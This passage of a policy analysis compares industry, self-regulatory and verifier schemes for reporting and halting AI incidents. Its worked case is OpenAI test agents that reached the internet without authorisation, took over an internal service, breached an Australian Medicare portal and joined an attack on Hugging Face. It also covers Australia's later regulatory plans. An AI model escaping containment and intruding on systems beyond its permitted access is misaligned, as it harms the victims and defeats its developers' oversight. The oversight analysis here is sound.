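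OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff saw the email the following afternoon. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, told the national signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September.

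OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency. It was unaware of the incident for about 54 days and spent the other 29 deciding what to do or say. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the 29 days, because a company cannot report something it has not noticed. Shortening the first period would have required better monitoring. The government's own delay came afterwards, and a proper contact point would have prevented much of it.

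### Who would have heard, and when

SAFA, the industry body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, is supposed to write rules for reporting incidents, but it has not published any. Its members would have to agree on which incidents count and how quickly to report them. OpenAI already had a timetable by 18 September, when an Australian ministerial aide cited news reports of it. The company would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. The longer period, counted from 12 August, would have ended on 28 August. But OpenAI decides which category each incident fits, and an industry body without an outside examiner could leave that decision with each member.

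The British press charter, the model for a recognised self-regulator, imposes no duty to report incidents, because a newspaper's mistakes are usually already public. It does require a whistleblowing hotline. With a similar hotline, a member of the OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in May could have warned a regulator if managers had ignored their concerns, though there is no evidence that anyone wanted to.

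FINRA, the model for a supervised SRO, generally requires its member firms to report serious matters within 30 days of when they knew or should have known about them. If an AI regulator had copied that rule, and the 30 days had started on 12 August, OpenAI's deadline would have been 11 September, and its email of 10 September would have been on time. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 15 August.

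The definition of an incident matters even more than the deadline. Suppose a code required developers to report, within 72 hours, any unauthorised internet access by a model in training or testing. OpenAI's team saw such access around 26 May, so the report would have been due by about 29 May, three weeks before the Medicare break-in and six weeks before the one at Hugging Face. The regulator might have ordered a search for similar behaviour elsewhere in the company. It might equally have filed the report and taken no further action, since OpenAI's own security leaders did not see the danger until much later. Even a search might have missed the Medicare agent, which was doing a different job and may have gone online by a permitted route.

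A designated verifier would have learned only what its contract entitled it to know. California's SB 813 would not have required it to include its findings about OpenAI in its yearly report to the state.

All four designs would also need a rule about telling the victim. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the Medicare breach without the agency's agreement. Withholding publication is sensible while a flaw remains open, but if the company and the victim both prefer silence, other organisations with the same weakness will not hear about it unless someone else also receives the report.

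### Records and the power to stop

The METR and Redwood analysis shows how much an investigation depends on who chooses its scope. The two organisations were in a similar position to designated verifiers, because the company they were examining invited them and set the dates. A law could give a verifier the right to follow the evidence back to May.

A recognised self-regulator would be in a stronger position, because the press charter requires members to cooperate with the regulator's investigations. FINRA can demand records and testimony, and can suspend and eventually expel a firm that refuses. The Cato Institute would let a private AI regulator compel disclosure only with prompt review by a federal agency. In July, that review could have taken up the whole short period between the discovery of the compromised service and the agents' return to the internet. A law could instead make the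 developer preserve its records at once and let the agency rule on access within a day or two.

The best chance to prevent the attack on Hugging Face was between 5 and 7 July, when OpenAI knew that agents had taken over an internal service and had to decide whether to restart the tests. A regulator with the power to stop training or testing could have asked for an explanation before the tests resumed. To use that power well, it would have had to hear about the problem almost immediately and understand it better than OpenAI's responders did. An examiner working inside the company could perhaps have done so by talking to the team that had seen the agents' notes in May, but a visiting inspector probably could not have.

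No reported plan gives SAFA the power to halt anything, and the press charter does not cover anything like a dangerous test. Thomas would leave suspensions to the agency that oversees the SRO. A verifier's refusal to approve the model would have little effect here, because it is a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows the limit of checking models only at release. American officials delayed its general release for testing, and it began on 9 July, the day after agents in OpenAI's own tests had got back online. Agents running a version of Sol without the public product's safeguards later took part in the Hugging Face attack. An accurate test of the public product could still have missed how OpenAI was handling the model internally.

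### Penalties and refusal

A company can face a penalty only if it has broken a rule. Neither break-in was intentional, so the most likely breaches would have been restarting the tests too soon and reporting the Medicare incident too late. The Australian authorities have imposed no penalty for either. The federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

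In the table, "written" means that the scheme named at the top of the column already has the rule. "Assumed" covers unfinished plans, proposals and changes that would be needed to adapt the scheme to AI.

| Question | Industry body (SAFA) | Recognised self-regulator (press charter) | Supervised SRO (FINRA) | Designated verifiers (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told, and when? | Assumed: SAFA, by a deadline its members choose | Assumed: the self-regulator, under a new reporting duty | Written: FINRA, generally within 30 days. Assumed: a shorter deadline for AI | Assumed: the verifier, if its contract provides for this |
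| Who can demand records? | Assumed: SAFA, if members agree by contract | Written: the self-regulator; members must cooperate | Written: FINRA and the SEC | Assumed: the verifier, within its contract |
| Who can halt training or release? | Assumed: only the developer | Written: the self-regulator cannot prevent publication. Assumed: an AI version could withhold approval of a release | Assumed: the government agency | Assumed: only the developer |
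| What sanction follows? | Assumed: criticism or expulsion | Written: a fine and a published compliance record | Written: a fine, suspension or expulsion, with appeal to the SEC | Written: none on the developer; the state can remove a bad verifier |
| What if the company refuses? | Assumed: it leaves and loses some reputation | Written: membership is voluntary, so it can leave and lose its legal protection | Written: it can lose the right to do business. Assumed: the same would apply to AI | Written: it need not hire a verifier |

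The supervised SRO has the most written rules, but Congress has passed no law that would apply them to AI. If OpenAI refused to hand over its records from May, SAFA could expel it, but would lose one of its three founders. A recognised self-regulator could fine OpenAI under its membership contract and sue for the money. OpenAI would then have to decide whether the legal advantages of membership were worth more than keeping the records private.

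### What a recognition body could do afterwards

A recognition body judges the self-regulator at intervals and has no power over its members. If one had existed in July, it could not have demanded OpenAI's records, stopped the tests or ordered the company to warn Hugging Face, even if the self-regulator had failed to do so.

Its main sanction is also too slow for an emergency. Suppose the body had opened an extra review on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's public statement, and finished it in two months. Under the press charter's timetable, it would then have had to give at least three months' notice before ending the self-regulator's certificate, which would have lasted until at least 22 December. Ending it sooner might not have helped, because members would have lost their reason to stay in the scheme while the regulator was still dealing with the incident.

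But the review could have been valuable. The recognition body could ask when the self-regulator first heard about the agents' behaviour, and whether the code covered near misses. It could also ask what the self-regulator did before the tests resumed on 7 July, and whether it accepted an outside investigation limited to seven days. Under the press charter, the body can withdraw recognition if it has too little information to judge, so a self-regulator with no records would risk losing recognition even if OpenAI had kept it uninformed.

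The recognition body could publish the answers and give notice of withdrawal, then cancel the notice if the regulator fixed the problems. For example, it could insist on a duty to report near misses and on the right to choose the scope of future investigations. This would not help Hugging Face, but it might prevent the next developer from restarting a test too early.

It could also do more before an incident. The press criteria do not require emergency drills, but criteria for AI could. Examiners might send the self-regulator a fictional report at night that a member's agents had entered a hospital's computers, then measure how long the self-regulator took to reach the hospital and the right officials. OpenAI's email sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours, the sort of failure a drill would expose.

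### Australia's answer

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would make safety rules for frontier developers compulsory. A summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to maintain security throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks, and respond to new standards. A new regulator would enforce the duties, with technical help from the AI Safety Institute.

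The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. It has not yet defined "frontier company", "reportable incident" or "rapidly". CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary.

On the same day, ministers accepted all 18 recommendations of government agencies' rapid review of the Medicare incident. They published the recommendations but not the review itself, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The recommendations are worded more cautiously than the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the review as recommending that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety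 reporting". The review also suggests exploring a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

These rules would have covered the Medicare agent, because the security duty applies during development. They would probably have required OpenAI to tell the government in August, depending on the deadline. Their coverage of the Hugging Face attack is less certain, since Australia may not require reports of incidents that affect only foreign companies.

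A bipartisan committee of Australia's parliament also wants closer inspection. In October it advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the committee asked for evaluators with "employee-like access" in its final report.

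### What is left for a recognised code

Under the Australian plan, the state would take over the most important powers in the table, including the powers to require incident reports and to penalise companies that refuse. A private code could still supply the detail, as codes already do in Australia for online safety. Industry associations draft those codes, and a public regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registers the ones that protect users well enough. In 2023 the commissioner registered six codes and rejected two, later replacing those two with binding standards. The government has not proposed the same arrangement for AI. Such an arrangement would differ from British recognition because a public regulator would approve and enforce the code itself, rather than certify a private body to enforce it.

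A recognised body might be more useful for developers that train their models abroad. The parliamentary committee suggests that these companies could meet the evaluation requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes and "related organisations". A private self-regulator with examiners inside OpenAI might qualify as a related organisation if Australia trusted it. Australia would then need to check its independence and competence, which is what a recognition body does. The Australian Computer Society has asked how anyone will know whether the people who test high-risk models are capable of doing so. The government has not yet answered the society, which has an interest in the question because it certifies technology professionals itself.

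A code could also collect reports of near misses too minor for the law to cover, like the sightings in May. The Australian committee wants to bar regulators from penalising a company on the basis of what it must tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, although they could still investigate independently. If reports to a private self-regulator lack that protection, a developer's lawyers may advise it to tell only the government. The law would have to protect the same report whether it goes to the government or the self-regulator.

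British legislators are moving in a similar direction. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that developers will disclose incidents. It wants a statutory regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee lists five approaches that may be needed together, from a legal duty to prevent harm to an international convention, but does not include a chartered recognition system. The new regulator could, however, require independent verification of developers' safety claims, and someone would then have to decide which verifiers are good enough.
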